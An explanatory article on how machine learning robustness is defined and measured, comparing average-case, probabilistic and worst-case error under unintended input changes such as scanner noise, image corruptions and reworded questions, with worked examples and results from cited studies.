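# Worst-Case Robustness of Machine Learning Models to Unintended Changes

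## What robustness means and what can change in a model's input

Robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs change. Some changes come from people who want the model to fail, but many happen without any such intent, as when a hospital recalibrates a scanner, snow covers half a road sign, or a patient mistypes a word. Security researchers test a model by searching for the most damaging change an attacker could make. People disagree about whether a model should face the same severe test where no attacker is likely, and the disagreement depends on how a few basic terms are defined.

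### Models, losses and test scores

A *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a chest X-ray, and returns a *prediction*, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia. The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. It is close to zero if the model gave a high probability to the right answer, and large if it gave a high probability to a wrong one. Training adjusts the model's numbers until the average loss over a collection of labelled examples is low. Developers then score the trained model on a *test set* of examples kept out of training, because a model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them.

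A test score is an estimate that assumes the training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution, as *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) explains. Under that assumption, a good score on a few thousand test images is good evidence about the next image from the same source, but weak evidence about images from anywhere else. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) repeats a stock example of a classifier that seems to recognise cows perfectly but in fact responds to grass. If the test photographs come from the same pastures as the training photographs, the score doesn't reveal the flaw, which appears only when the classifier is tested on photographs of cows without grass, such as on a beach. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) describes the general pattern as impressive accuracy under training conditions followed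 by failure in "spectacular or unexpected ways" in real use. *Distribution shift* is the usual name for a gap between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use.

### A definition with four parts

Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers on the subject and concluded that the notion was ill-defined. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote offered a repair in the journal *Synthese* in 2023, and later writers, Hornischer among them, have built on it. Their definition has four parts. The *target* is the thing that ought to stay stable. The *modifier* is the thing that changes. The *domain* is the range of changes that count, and the *tolerance* is how far the target may move. In symbols, with target $T$, modifier $M$, domain $D$, tolerance $\alpha$ and some measure of distance $d$, the target is robust if

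$$d\big(T,\ T_{do(M=m)}\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D.$$

The notation $do(M=m)$ comes from the theory of causation and means that someone sets the modifier to the value $m$, or could.

Take an X-ray classifier and changes of brightness. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, multiplied every pixel of their chest images by 0.3, 0.6, 1.6 or 2.2, to stand for differences of exposure between scanners. Brightness is the modifier, and those four factors are the domain. The target is a score called AUROC: the probability that the model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, here averaged over 14 disease labels. Coin-flipping earns 0.5. Suppose the tolerance is a loss of 0.05. At the brightest setting the model I-JEPA fell from 0.65 to 0.63 and stayed within it, while RadJEPA fell from 0.63 to 0.53 and did not. (Neither model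 is good enough for a clinic to begin with, and a model that starts near 0.5 has little left to lose.)

The order reverses with another modifier. Under the strongest random noise in the same experiment, I-JEPA dropped to 0.54, while RadJEPA scored 0.64. RadJEPA's score was slightly higher than on clean images, but with 1,000 test images that difference is probably chance. So a claim that one of these models is "more robust" than the other is true or false only for a specified modifier.

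The domain matters just as much. *EMFE* is a program that sorts images of blood cells into malaria-infected and healthy. *EMFE* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.943 on unaltered images, 0.942 on images dimmed by 30% and 0.924 on images brightened by 30%. A developer who cared only about brightness and tolerated a drop of two percentage points would accept the program. But accuracy falls to 0.515 when contrast is reduced by 30%, which the brightness results give no reason to expect. The program identifies parasites as spots that stand out from their surroundings, and at low contrast it finds spurious spots all over the cell, so it flags every infected cell and more than 99% of the healthy ones.

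The tolerable loss depends on the stakes. Ben Braiek and Khomh, who restate the definition for changes in a model's input, would allow a much smaller loss for a clinical model than for a spam filter.

The words "for every" in the formula mean that each point in the domain counts equally, however rarely it occurs, so one bad contrast setting is enough to break robustness. The malaria program's mean accuracy over six changes of brightness, contrast and hue is a tolerable 0.87, but that mean plays no part in the definition. Robustness is therefore already a worst-case standard in one respect, but the target can itself be an average. AUROC pools all the patients in a test set, so a hospital that demands a stable AUROC at every brightness setting has asked for a worst case over settings and an average over patients. That combination may be sensible, but the hospital should be aware that it has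 chosen it.

### Perturbation sets

A *perturbation* is a change to a model's input, whatever its cause. A *perturbation set* is the set of changes under which a model must behave acceptably, so it serves as the domain for a single input. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) informally defines the set for an input $x$ as the examples that people consider equivalent to $x$. Every perturbation set therefore depends on a human judgement about which differences should not matter.

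The simplest sets contain small numerical noise:

$$S(x) = \{\, x + \delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change, $\epsilon$ is a limit on its size, and $p$ determines how that size is measured. Tocchetti and colleagues list the common choices. With $p=0$ the size is the number of pixels that differ, with $p=2$ it is straight-line distance, and with $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any one pixel. A typical limit for $p=\infty$ is 4/255, which lets each pixel change by at most four of the 255 steps between black and white, a difference viewers seldom notice.

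Such a ball poorly describes realistic changes like blur, rotation or different weather. Rotating an image by ten degrees, for example, can change many pixels by a large amount without changing the image's meaning. A researcher can define a set of rotations as a range of angles, but has no formula for how daylight changes the look of a room. Wong and Kolter therefore learned such sets from pairs of images, for instance photographs of one scene under different lamps. Their method trains a generator $g$ that takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$ and returns an altered image. The perturbation set is everything $g$ can produce while $z$ stays within a fixed size. They want the set to contain a close match to each real altered image, which matters when searching for the worst change. They also want it to give real alterations a high probability, which matters when drawing changes at random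 to estimate an average. An extremely large set could meet the first requirement and still fail the second.

Sentences have no obvious distance between them, so researchers usually represent meaning-preserving changes of wording with a finite list. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase each question in several ways and threw out rewordings that shared too many words with the original. They then used a language model to check whether both versions requested exactly the same information, and a separate program to test whether each version logically implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs and judged that the two questions matched in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, so a few rewordings that change the meaning remain on the list.

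Hornischer proves that if the perturbation set has the same size $\epsilon$ for every input, no useful classifier can be fully robust. Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits must meet this requirement: whenever it labels a realistic image "2", it gives the same label to every realistic image within distance $\epsilon$. Suppose also that a chain of realistic images, each within $\epsilon$ of the next, connects any digit to any other. If the classifier labels one image "2", it must give the next image in the chain the same label, then the one after that, and eventually a picture of a 7. It must therefore label either every realistic image "2" or none of them. Hornischer considers letting $\epsilon$ vary from input to input, which avoids this problem but gives too weak a guarantee, and finds a probabilistic version more promising. Developers commonly report the share of test images for which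 the requirement holds instead of demanding that it hold for all images.

### Two separate questions: cause and scoring

None of these sets specifies who makes the change. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) describes its perturbation set as the changes "an adversary might attack with", but all its equations hold without an adversary.

An *attack* is a change to a model's input made by someone who wants the model to fail. An *unintended change* is any change not made to cause failure; much of the literature calls it natural or non-adversarial. How to measure the error is a separate question. *Average-case error* is the expected error over inputs and changes drawn from a stated distribution. *Worst-case error* is the error under the most damaging change in the perturbation set, whether or not anyone would choose it. *Probabilistic robustness*, the probability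 that a prediction stays correct under a randomly drawn change, lies between the two.

Researchers mostly classify robustness by what causes the change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, and Tocchetti and colleagues both found two common categories, adversarial and natural robustness. The problem is that each category tends to come with its own way of scoring. Researchers search for the highest loss when they study attacks, but measure average performance when they study unintended changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that Hendrycks and Dietterich, who built a widely used set of image corruptions, defined robustness to them as average-case performance. *AgentHijack* (2026) does the same for common faults in the environment of computer-use agents, which are programs that operate a computer for a person.

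The habit is not universal. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing, separates the motive of defending against an attacker (as with a spam detector that somebody wants to fool) from that of measuring the worst case (as with the vision system of a self-driving car). *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that adversarial robustness need not be a valid measure of robustness to noise, measurement error, data drift or faulty processing. That is a good reason not to use an attacker's perturbation set to test for scanner faults. The argument does not rule out a worst-case score over a set of realistic scanner faults, which is a different quantity.

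Pairing each cause of change with each of the two extreme ways of scoring gives four combinations. A single experiment can cover both combinations that involve attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten image classifiers under several kinds of limit, although their reported robustness rested on only one kind, the largest change to any pixel. For unintended changes scored on average, *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared chest X-ray models by mean average precision, a ranking score between 0 and 1. The challenge enlarged or shrank each test image by 10%, shifted it by 10% along each axis and added noise half the time.

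| Cause of the change | Scored on average | Scored by the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Averaged over several kinds of attack, robustness in *Auto-ART* is 12.3 points lower than under the single kind | Scored by the worst kind of attack, it is 23.5 points lower |
| Unintended change | One random alteration per X-ray takes the best model of Dong and colleagues from 0.585 to 0.529 | GPT-4.1 is right in every wording on 58.5% of the questions of Faghih and colleagues |

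People most often overlook the bottom right cell. Faghih and colleagues describe their rewordings as non-adversarial because nobody chose them to make a model fail. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% correctly in the original wording and 73.7% on average across wordings, but it answered only 58.5% correctly in *all* wordings. The first two figures are close because rewording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, so comparing them hides how much wording matters.

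Some of the 15-point gap may come from the few rewordings that changed a question's meaning, because a single bad rewording can make a question count as failed under the strict score. Faghih and colleagues repeated the validation with stricter judges, and their conclusions held. The strict score certainly errs in the other direction too, because the list of wordings is finite and adding more could only lower it. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but the study's best performer, a Qwen model with step-by-step reasoning, shows the same pattern. It averages 80.3% across wordings and answers 69.8% of questions correctly in every wording.

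*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) applies worst-case methods to natural variation in images, and describes "adversaries which change an input datum by subjecting it to natural variation". The adversary here is a *worst-case search*, an algorithm that looks for the most damaging change in the set of allowed changes, rather than a person. The search runs the same way whether or not there is a real attacker.

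Even a worst-case score is usually an average over inputs. For a reported 90% accuracy under attack with a limit of 4/255, evaluators used the most damaging change the search could find for each image, then averaged the results over the images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that such a figure gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack. The 58.5% figure is likewise an average over questions, with each question scored on its worst wording. A user whose question falls in the other 41.5% can't learn from it which phrasing will fail.

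## Measuring average, probable and worst-case error

Average-case, probabilistic and worst-case scores all summarize a model's losses under many possible changes to an input as a single number, then average that number over a test set. They differ mainly in how they summarize the losses, and the resulting scores can differ greatly. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an image classifier on images it normally classifies correctly, allowing changes of up to 16/255 per pixel. It still classified 97% of them correctly under random changes, but none under the most damaging changes.

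### Three ways to score one input

Let $h$ be a classifier, $x$ an input whose correct label is $y$, and $\ell$ the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the set of allowed changes $\delta$. Average-case error also needs a distribution $r$ that specifies how often each change occurs:

$$\text{Average}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

In words: draw an input, draw a change, record the loss, and average over many draws. Worst-case error replaces the inner average with a maximum:

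$$\text{Worst}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(h(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The formula has no $r$ in it, because how often a change occurs makes no difference to the worst case.

The probabilistic robustness of a single input is the share of random changes that leave the prediction correct:

$$\text{PR}(x,y) = \Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the mean probability of a correct answer over all inputs is one minus the average-case error. These probabilities therefore give a separate score only when they are used for more than this mean, such as by comparing each input's probability with a threshold. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, argue for reporting the mean itself, which they call "tower robustness". With uniform noise, this is the same as average-case accuracy.

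Two hypothetical classifiers, each tested on 100 inputs, can have the same average-case error but very different worst-case errors. For every input, 1% of the possible changes make classifier A err. Classifier B errs under every change to one input and never errs on the other 99. Both have an average-case error of 1%, but the worst-case error is 100% for A and 1% for B. A is useless against an attacker, but it may well be the better choice against random scanner noise, because a second scan would nearly always correct its mistake, while B would get the same patient wrong every time.

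Some researchers measure robustness by counting changed predictions instead of wrong ones, including Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* and Scher and Trügler in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*. By this measure, a classifier is perfectly robust on an input if it makes the same wrong prediction however the input is perturbed. Scher and Trügler ignore correctness because the right answer is often unknown. For example, if an applicant complains about being rejected by an insurer's model, the insurer wants to show that slightly different details would have led to the same decision.

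Average-case error is easy to estimate by sampling, but worst-case error is not. Computing it exactly requires solving, for every test input, a problem with no known fast general method, so evaluators search for errors instead. A common search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that raises the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. Mu and Lim point out that finding an error proves the model can fail on that input, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. The accuracy measured by a search is therefore an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. Mathematical proofs can provide a lower bound, but the gap between the two is usually wide. A model can also rank well just because the search works badly on it.

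### Scores in between

In 2021, Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a scale that runs from one extreme to the other:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\big[\ell(h(x+\delta),y)^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The evaluator raises every loss to the power $q$, averages the results, and takes the $q$-th root. (This $q$ is unrelated to the $p$ that measures the size of a change.) At $q=1$ the score is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, the large losses dominate and the score approaches the maximum. Suppose an input has a loss of 0.1 under 99% of changes and a loss of 10 under the remaining 1%. Its score is 0.2 at $q=1$, 1.0 at $q=2$, 6.3 at $q=10$ and 9.5 at $q=100$.

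Plain random sampling fails at large $q$ because the answer then depends on rare large losses that a random sample usually misses. Rice and colleagues used path sampling, a method from physics. It raises an exponent $t$ from 0 to $q$ in equal steps, and at each step it draws a change $\delta$ with probability proportional to $\ell^{\,t}\,r(\delta)$. The first draws are ordinary random noise, and later ones increasingly concentrate on damaging changes. The estimate is the geometric mean of the losses from all the draws.

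The use of a geometric mean follows from a short calculation. Let $z(t)$ be the average of $\ell^{\,t}$ under $r$. The slope of $\log z(t)$ is the average of $\log \ell$ under the stage-$t$ distribution. Integrating this slope from 0 to $q$ gives $\log z(q)$, and dividing by $q$ gives the logarithm of the score. The average of $\log \ell$ over evenly spaced stages estimates this logarithm, so the geometric mean of the losses estimates the score.

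The method was tested on three networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. One was trained normally, one on images with random noise, and one adversarially, meaning on images with the most damaging changes a search can find. Lower losses are better.

| Training | $q=1$ (average) | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
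| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network is the worst of the three at $q=1$, second at $q=10$, and clearly the best from $q=100$ on, so which network to recommend depends on the value of $q$. The sampling method also affects the estimated scores. Plain random draws give the ordinary network a score of only 1.216 at $q=1000$.

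Even at $q=1000$, the ordinary network's score is far below the worst loss. Imperfect sampling may explain part of the gap, but the high dimension of the images would produce one even with a perfect sampler. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a cube two thirds as wide as the allowed set in every direction fills only about $10^{-541}$ of the set's volume. If all the loss came from changes inside that cube, the score at $q=1000$ would be 3.5 times smaller than the maximum. The gap nearly closes when changes have only a few dimensions. For flips, small rotations, rescaling and cropping, the ordinary network scored 4.9 at $q=1000$, and the worst loss found was 5.6.

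The trouble with $q$ is that nobody can say what $q=100$ means for a hospital. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, raised this objection, and raised it equally against a similar "soft maximum" score, $\tfrac{1}{t}\log \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}[e^{t\ell}]$, in which a larger $t$ gives more weight to large losses. They wanted a dial that people could read. Their score has a tolerance $\rho$, and an input counts as a failure only if more than a fraction $\rho$ of changes cause an error:

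$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\Big[\ \Pr_{\delta\sim r}\big[h(x+\delta)\neq y\big] > \rho\ \Big].$$

At a tolerance of 1%, classifier A above has no failures and classifier B has one in a hundred. For other losses, the score of an input is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. The evaluator in effect discards the worst fraction $\rho$ of the changes and reports the highest loss among the rest. Even $\rho=0$ is slightly more lenient than the true worst case, because it ignores failures with probability zero, such as a failure at a single point that random noise would never hit exactly.

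This tolerance is easy to interpret, but the score ignores how large the discarded losses are. The earlier input, with a loss of 0.1 under 99% of changes and 10 under the rest, scores 10 for any tolerance below 1% and 0.1 for any tolerance from 1% upwards. It would still score 0.1 at those higher tolerances if the discarded losses were 10,000 instead of 10. The score at $\rho=1/2$ is the median loss, which Robey and colleagues equate with the average when the noise is symmetric. This isn't right in general, because symmetric noise can produce very lopsided losses. In this example, the median is 0.1 and the average is about 0.2.

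Mu and Lim object that someone has to justify the tolerance, and that results under different tolerances aren't comparable. They also object on statistical grounds to how Robey and colleagues checked the tolerance, which was with 100 random changes per input. If the true error rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 draws show no error. Mu and Lim recommend an exact binomial test instead. An evaluator using this test needs 299 changes in a row without an error to show that the error rate is below 1% at the usual 5% significance level.

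### The worst group and the worst distribution

All these scores look for trouble among the changes to one input and then average over inputs. An evaluator can also do the reverse, averaging within each population and taking the maximum over populations. *Worst-group error* is

$$\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs in group $g$, for instance the patients of one hospital. If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients at a large hospital and 60% of 100 patients at a small one, its overall accuracy is 91.5% and its worst-group accuracy is 60%. *Worst-distribution error* generalises this by replacing the list of groups with a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions:

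$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big].$$

The set might contain every distribution within some distance of the training data. If it contains only mixtures of known groups, the largest error over the set is again the worst-group error, because a mixture's error is a weighted average of its groups' errors and can't exceed the largest of them.

Worst-case error depends on whether the evaluator takes the maximum over changes before or after averaging over inputs. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer for one of two patients under one scanner setting, and for the other patient under a second setting. If each setting counts as a group, the worst-group error is 50%. If the evaluator picks the worst setting separately for each patient, the error is 100%. The second figure can never be lower than the first. The first is relevant when a change affects every input at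 once, as when a hospital recalibrates its scanner, and the second when the change can differ between inputs, as when patients each choose their own wording.

Worst-group error is also easy to overestimate from small samples. If a model's true error rate is 10% at each of 20 hospitals and it is tested on 50 patients per hospital, the highest measured error rate will typically be about 18% by chance alone.

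Common-corruption benchmarks contain natural groups of this kind, though most people average over them. The image benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich applies 15 types of damage to test images at five levels of severity, including several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as fog and snow, and digital faults such as low contrast or heavy compression. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested most of these corruptions on a network for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on a copy trained on images with Gaussian noise. Noise training raised mean accuracy on corruptions other than Gaussian noise from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy on the worst type also rose, from 26.4% (a blur like frosted glass) to 33.0% (zoom blur). But accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% in fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% at altered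 contrast. Adversarial training had a similar side effect on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the most severe contrast change was about 86% for an ordinary network and 55% for the adversarially trained one.

They also happened to find that Hendrycks and Dietterich had accidentally added an unlisted corruption to their benchmark by distributing the damaged ImageNet pictures as compressed JPEG files. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate when the program added the noise directly and 10% accurate on the compressed files, although people can hardly see the difference. Apart from such accidents, a benchmark covers only the changes its makers thought of.

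### From random noise to the nearest error

A low error rate in random noise may seem to have little to do with the worst case. For a linear classifier, though, each determines the other. Such a classifier computes $w\cdot x+b$ and decides by the sign, so its decision boundary is a flat surface. Suppose it gets $x$ right, and the boundary lies at distance $d$. Now add Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate, and assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single number $u$, the projection of $\delta$ onto one direction, and it follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ however many coordinates the input has. The classifier errs when $u>d$, so the error rate is

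$$m=\Pr(u>d)=1-\Phi(d/s), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the normal quantile $\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ is the number of standard deviations above its mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability $m$.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, $s=0.1$, and the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies. The quantile is 2.33, so the nearest error is at distance $2.33s$, or about 0.23. A typical noise vector has length $s\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over the coordinates, a change of length 0.23 alters each colour value by less than a sixth of one step on the usual 255-step scale.

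Random noise can have a large norm, but it almost never points toward the nearest part of the decision boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe the same pattern for neural networks, where the boundary is usually far from the image in a slice of image space along two random directions.

Lowering the error rate increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. If the rate falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the quantile rises from 2.33 to 4.75, and the distance rises from 0.23 to 0.48. A distance of 1 would require an error rate below $10^{-23}$, which is too low to confirm by random testing.

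Neural networks aren't linear, so the formula has to be tested on them experimentally. Ford and colleagues took several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found, for each test image, the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, its distance was close to what the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from the formula the most, with errors farther away than predicted. The match can be rough for a single image. At $s=0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula puts the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

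This describes networks from 2019 and earlier, and even then there was an exception. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes but did no better in noise.

There is also a theorem for all classifiers, linear or not, but it bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. If a classifier errs on a fraction $m$ of noisy copies (with $m$ below one half), then at least half of the noisy copies lie within $s\,\Phi^{-1}(1-m)$ of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and flat boundaries are the best possible case for a given error rate. Ford and colleagues compared five networks with this limit and found that they came close to it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proved a similar bound for a simple artificial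 dataset.

No such theorem applies to the clean image. A classifier could err exactly when the noise vector is longer than 38.96. Like the linear classifier, it would err on about 1% of noisy copies, but the error nearest to the clean image would be at a distance of 38.96 rather than 0.23. This example is artificial, but it shows that an error rate in noise determines the worst case only under an assumption about the shape of the boundary.

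Ford and colleagues drew a practical lesson that doesn't depend on the exact formula, which is that measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise can help detect defences that don't work. Several published defences had caused gradient-based searches to fail by making the gradients vanish, without making the network any more robust. None of the ones they tested improved accuracy in noise. A noise test takes little compute and needs no gradients, so it would have indicated a problem.

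### When distance gives the wrong ranking

Since the distance to the nearest error is a single number for each input, some researchers have proposed it as a general measure of how far to trust a prediction. For a linear classifier and one fixed kind of noise this works, because a larger $d$ always means a smaller $m$. Scher and Trügler show that it can fail as soon as the boundary bends. Take two inputs, each with two features:

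```
     Input A                        Input B

             |                          label 2
             |                       +-----------+
    label 1  |  label 2              |           |
             |                       |  label 1  |
        A----|               label 2 |     B-----|  label 2
         1.0 |                       |       1.2 |
             |                       |           |
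             |                       +-----------+

label 2
```

An input can be farther from the decision boundary than another and still be more likely to change class under random noise. For example, input A is 1.0 from a straight boundary, and input B is at the center of a square boundary, 1.2 from each side. An attacker would need a smaller change to alter the prediction for A. But if both features vary with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the prediction for A changes only when the noise toward the boundary exceeds 1.0, which happens 16% of the time. The prediction for B changes when either feature moves more than 1.2 in either direction, which happens 41% of the time.

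Even when a boundary is perfectly straight, the distance to it can mislead if the noise is larger in some directions than in others. Suppose one feature comes from a precise thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the other from a poor humidity sensor with a standard deviation of 1. An input that is 1.0 from a boundary in the temperature direction changes label about 0.04% of the time, while an input at the same distance in the humidity direction changes label 16% of the time. Scher and Trügler considered measuring the probability of the nearest error instead of its distance, but rejected this because it handles the two sensors correctly and still gets cases like A and B wrong. The nearest error to B is less probable than the nearest error to A, but B has more ways to fail.

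Their own measure is the probability that the prediction changes, estimated by sampling from a noise model that an expert writes for each input. They compared it with distance on two small standard datasets, using 10,000 samples per input. They used a random forest (a vote among small decision trees) for the Iris flower data and a neural network for the Ionosphere radar data. On both datasets, the two measures gave partly different rankings of the inputs, and how well they agreed depended on the assumed size of the noise. Distance also gave higher robustness scores to inputs farther from any boundary, even where the chance of a change was already practically zero.

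These are toy problems with invented noise. The uncertainty of a sampled proportion depends on the number of samples, not the number of features. With 10,000 samples, a 1% chance of change can be estimated to within about 0.1 percentage points, whether the input is a flower's measurements or a photograph. Scher and Trügler therefore seem too pessimistic in expecting their sampling approach to break down for inputs with many features. They reason that exploring the space would take too many samples. Very rare errors do require huge samples, but the more serious difficulty is specifying a believable noise distribution for 150,528 pixel values.

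### When nobody knows the noise distribution

The assumed distribution can matter even in a small problem. When Scher and Trügler let the noise in different features be correlated, keeping its total variance the same, the estimates for the Iris flowers changed noticeably, while those for Ionosphere hardly did. For images, researchers mostly assume Gaussian or uniform noise, and Wang and colleagues note that these choices are illustrations that nobody derived from a real camera. Their remedy is to specify a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of admissible noise distributions, and to report the probability of a correct answer under the least favourable one:

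$$\text{NPPR}(x,y)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

Non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) takes the worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions of changes, while ordinary worst-case error takes the worst case over single changes. NPPR is at most the probabilistic robustness under each distribution in $\mathcal{P}$ and at least the worst-case accuracy. It equals worst-case accuracy if $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution on the allowed set of changes, including those that put all their probability on one change.

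To estimate it, Wang and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and train a second, small network to produce damaging noise:

1. The small network outputs a mixture of $K$ Gaussian distributions. In different versions this mixture is the same for all images, or depends on the image, on its correct label, or on both.
2. The program draws a change from the mixture in a low-dimensional space, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and squeezes it so that no pixel moves by more than the limit.
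3. It computes the margin, which is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, and adjusts the mixture to shrink the margin. Only training images that the classifier gets right take part. (Choosing one of $K$ Gaussians is an all-or-nothing step without a gradient, so during training a weighted blend of all $K$ stands in for the choice.)
4. After 50 passes through the training data, the program draws fresh noise for test images that the classifier gets right, and reports how often it stays right.

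The results below are for ordinary ResNet18 networks. The noise depends on both the image and its label, and it changes each pixel by at most 16/255. AutoAttack, in the last column, is a standard package of worst-case searches. All figures are percentages of the images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Dataset | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
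| CIFAR-10 | 97.2 | 95.3 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 58.7 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 95.2 | 92.3 | 53.2 | 0.0 |

The learned noise also reveals differences between networks that score almost the same under fixed noise. Wang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks on all three datasets scored between 99.7% and 100% under Gaussian and uniform noise, but between 90% and 96% under learned noise.

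Such percentages can be misleading because they exclude the images a network misclassifies before any change. The adversarially trained ResNet18 for Tiny ImageNet scores 91% under learned noise, but it classifies only 21% of the unaltered images correctly. The ordinary network scores 53% under the same noise, but it classifies 57% of the unaltered images correctly. It therefore gets about 30% of all images right under learned noise, which is more than the adversarially trained network gets right without noise.

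Wang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which is true compared with assuming Gaussian noise, but it isn't a guaranteed lower bound. The small network can produce only some of the admissible distributions, and its training may stop before it finds the worst of those, so the true minimum is at or below the estimate. The main results used 50 passes, but in a trial on a small part of CIFAR-10 with $K=3$, the estimate fell from 0.39 after 100 passes to 0.31 after 300 and 0.25 after 500, and might have fallen further with more.

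Their comparison of versions also suggests that the search fails to find the worst noise. Noise that may depend on the image can do everything that image-independent noise can, so a perfect search would never give it a higher score. But with $K=7$ on CIFAR-10, letting the noise depend on the image raised the estimate from 73.3% to 84.2% when the noise ignored the label, and from 64.9% to 76.3% when it depended on the label. At least two of these four estimates are therefore more than ten points too high, and one of those two is for the version in the main results.

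The total running time is also much longer than the scoring time. Scoring the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 takes about 4 seconds, compared with 30 for AutoAttack, but fitting the noise first takes 69 seconds per pass, or nearly an hour for 50 passes.

Choosing a set of distributions instead of a single one still requires judgement about which noise is realistic. If the set is too broad, the score falls to the worst case, which is zero for these networks. Noise that depends on the correct label is a strange model of an accident, since a scanner has no access to the patient's diagnosis. For a fault that affects all images alike, the natural choice is the version in which the noise depends on neither image nor label, which gives 73.3%.

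## The case for and against worst-case tests where no attacker is expected

Worst-case error is useful to a developer who can't specify a believable noise distribution, but a model can score badly on it because of failures that nobody will ever encounter. Researchers have argued about this since at least 2018, and some have contributed to both sides. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote a guide that recommends worst-case tests for reasons other than security, and a long critique of how researchers use such tests. He also worked on the experiment behind the most fully developed compromise between the two positions.

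### What random trials miss

The guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives three reasons to test a model against a determined adversary. First, a developer may expect real attackers. Second, a researcher may want to compare machines with people, since a network with superhuman accuracy on ordinary images can do worse than random guessing on images found by an adversarial search. The third reason applies even without an attacker. Real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and searching for the most damaging input estimates the worst that this randomness could do.

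Suppose a system fails once in a billion runs, and a tester gives it a million random trials. The probability of seeing at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0009995,$$

or just under 0.1%. More than 999 testers in 1,000 would see a spotless record, exactly as they would with a system that never fails.

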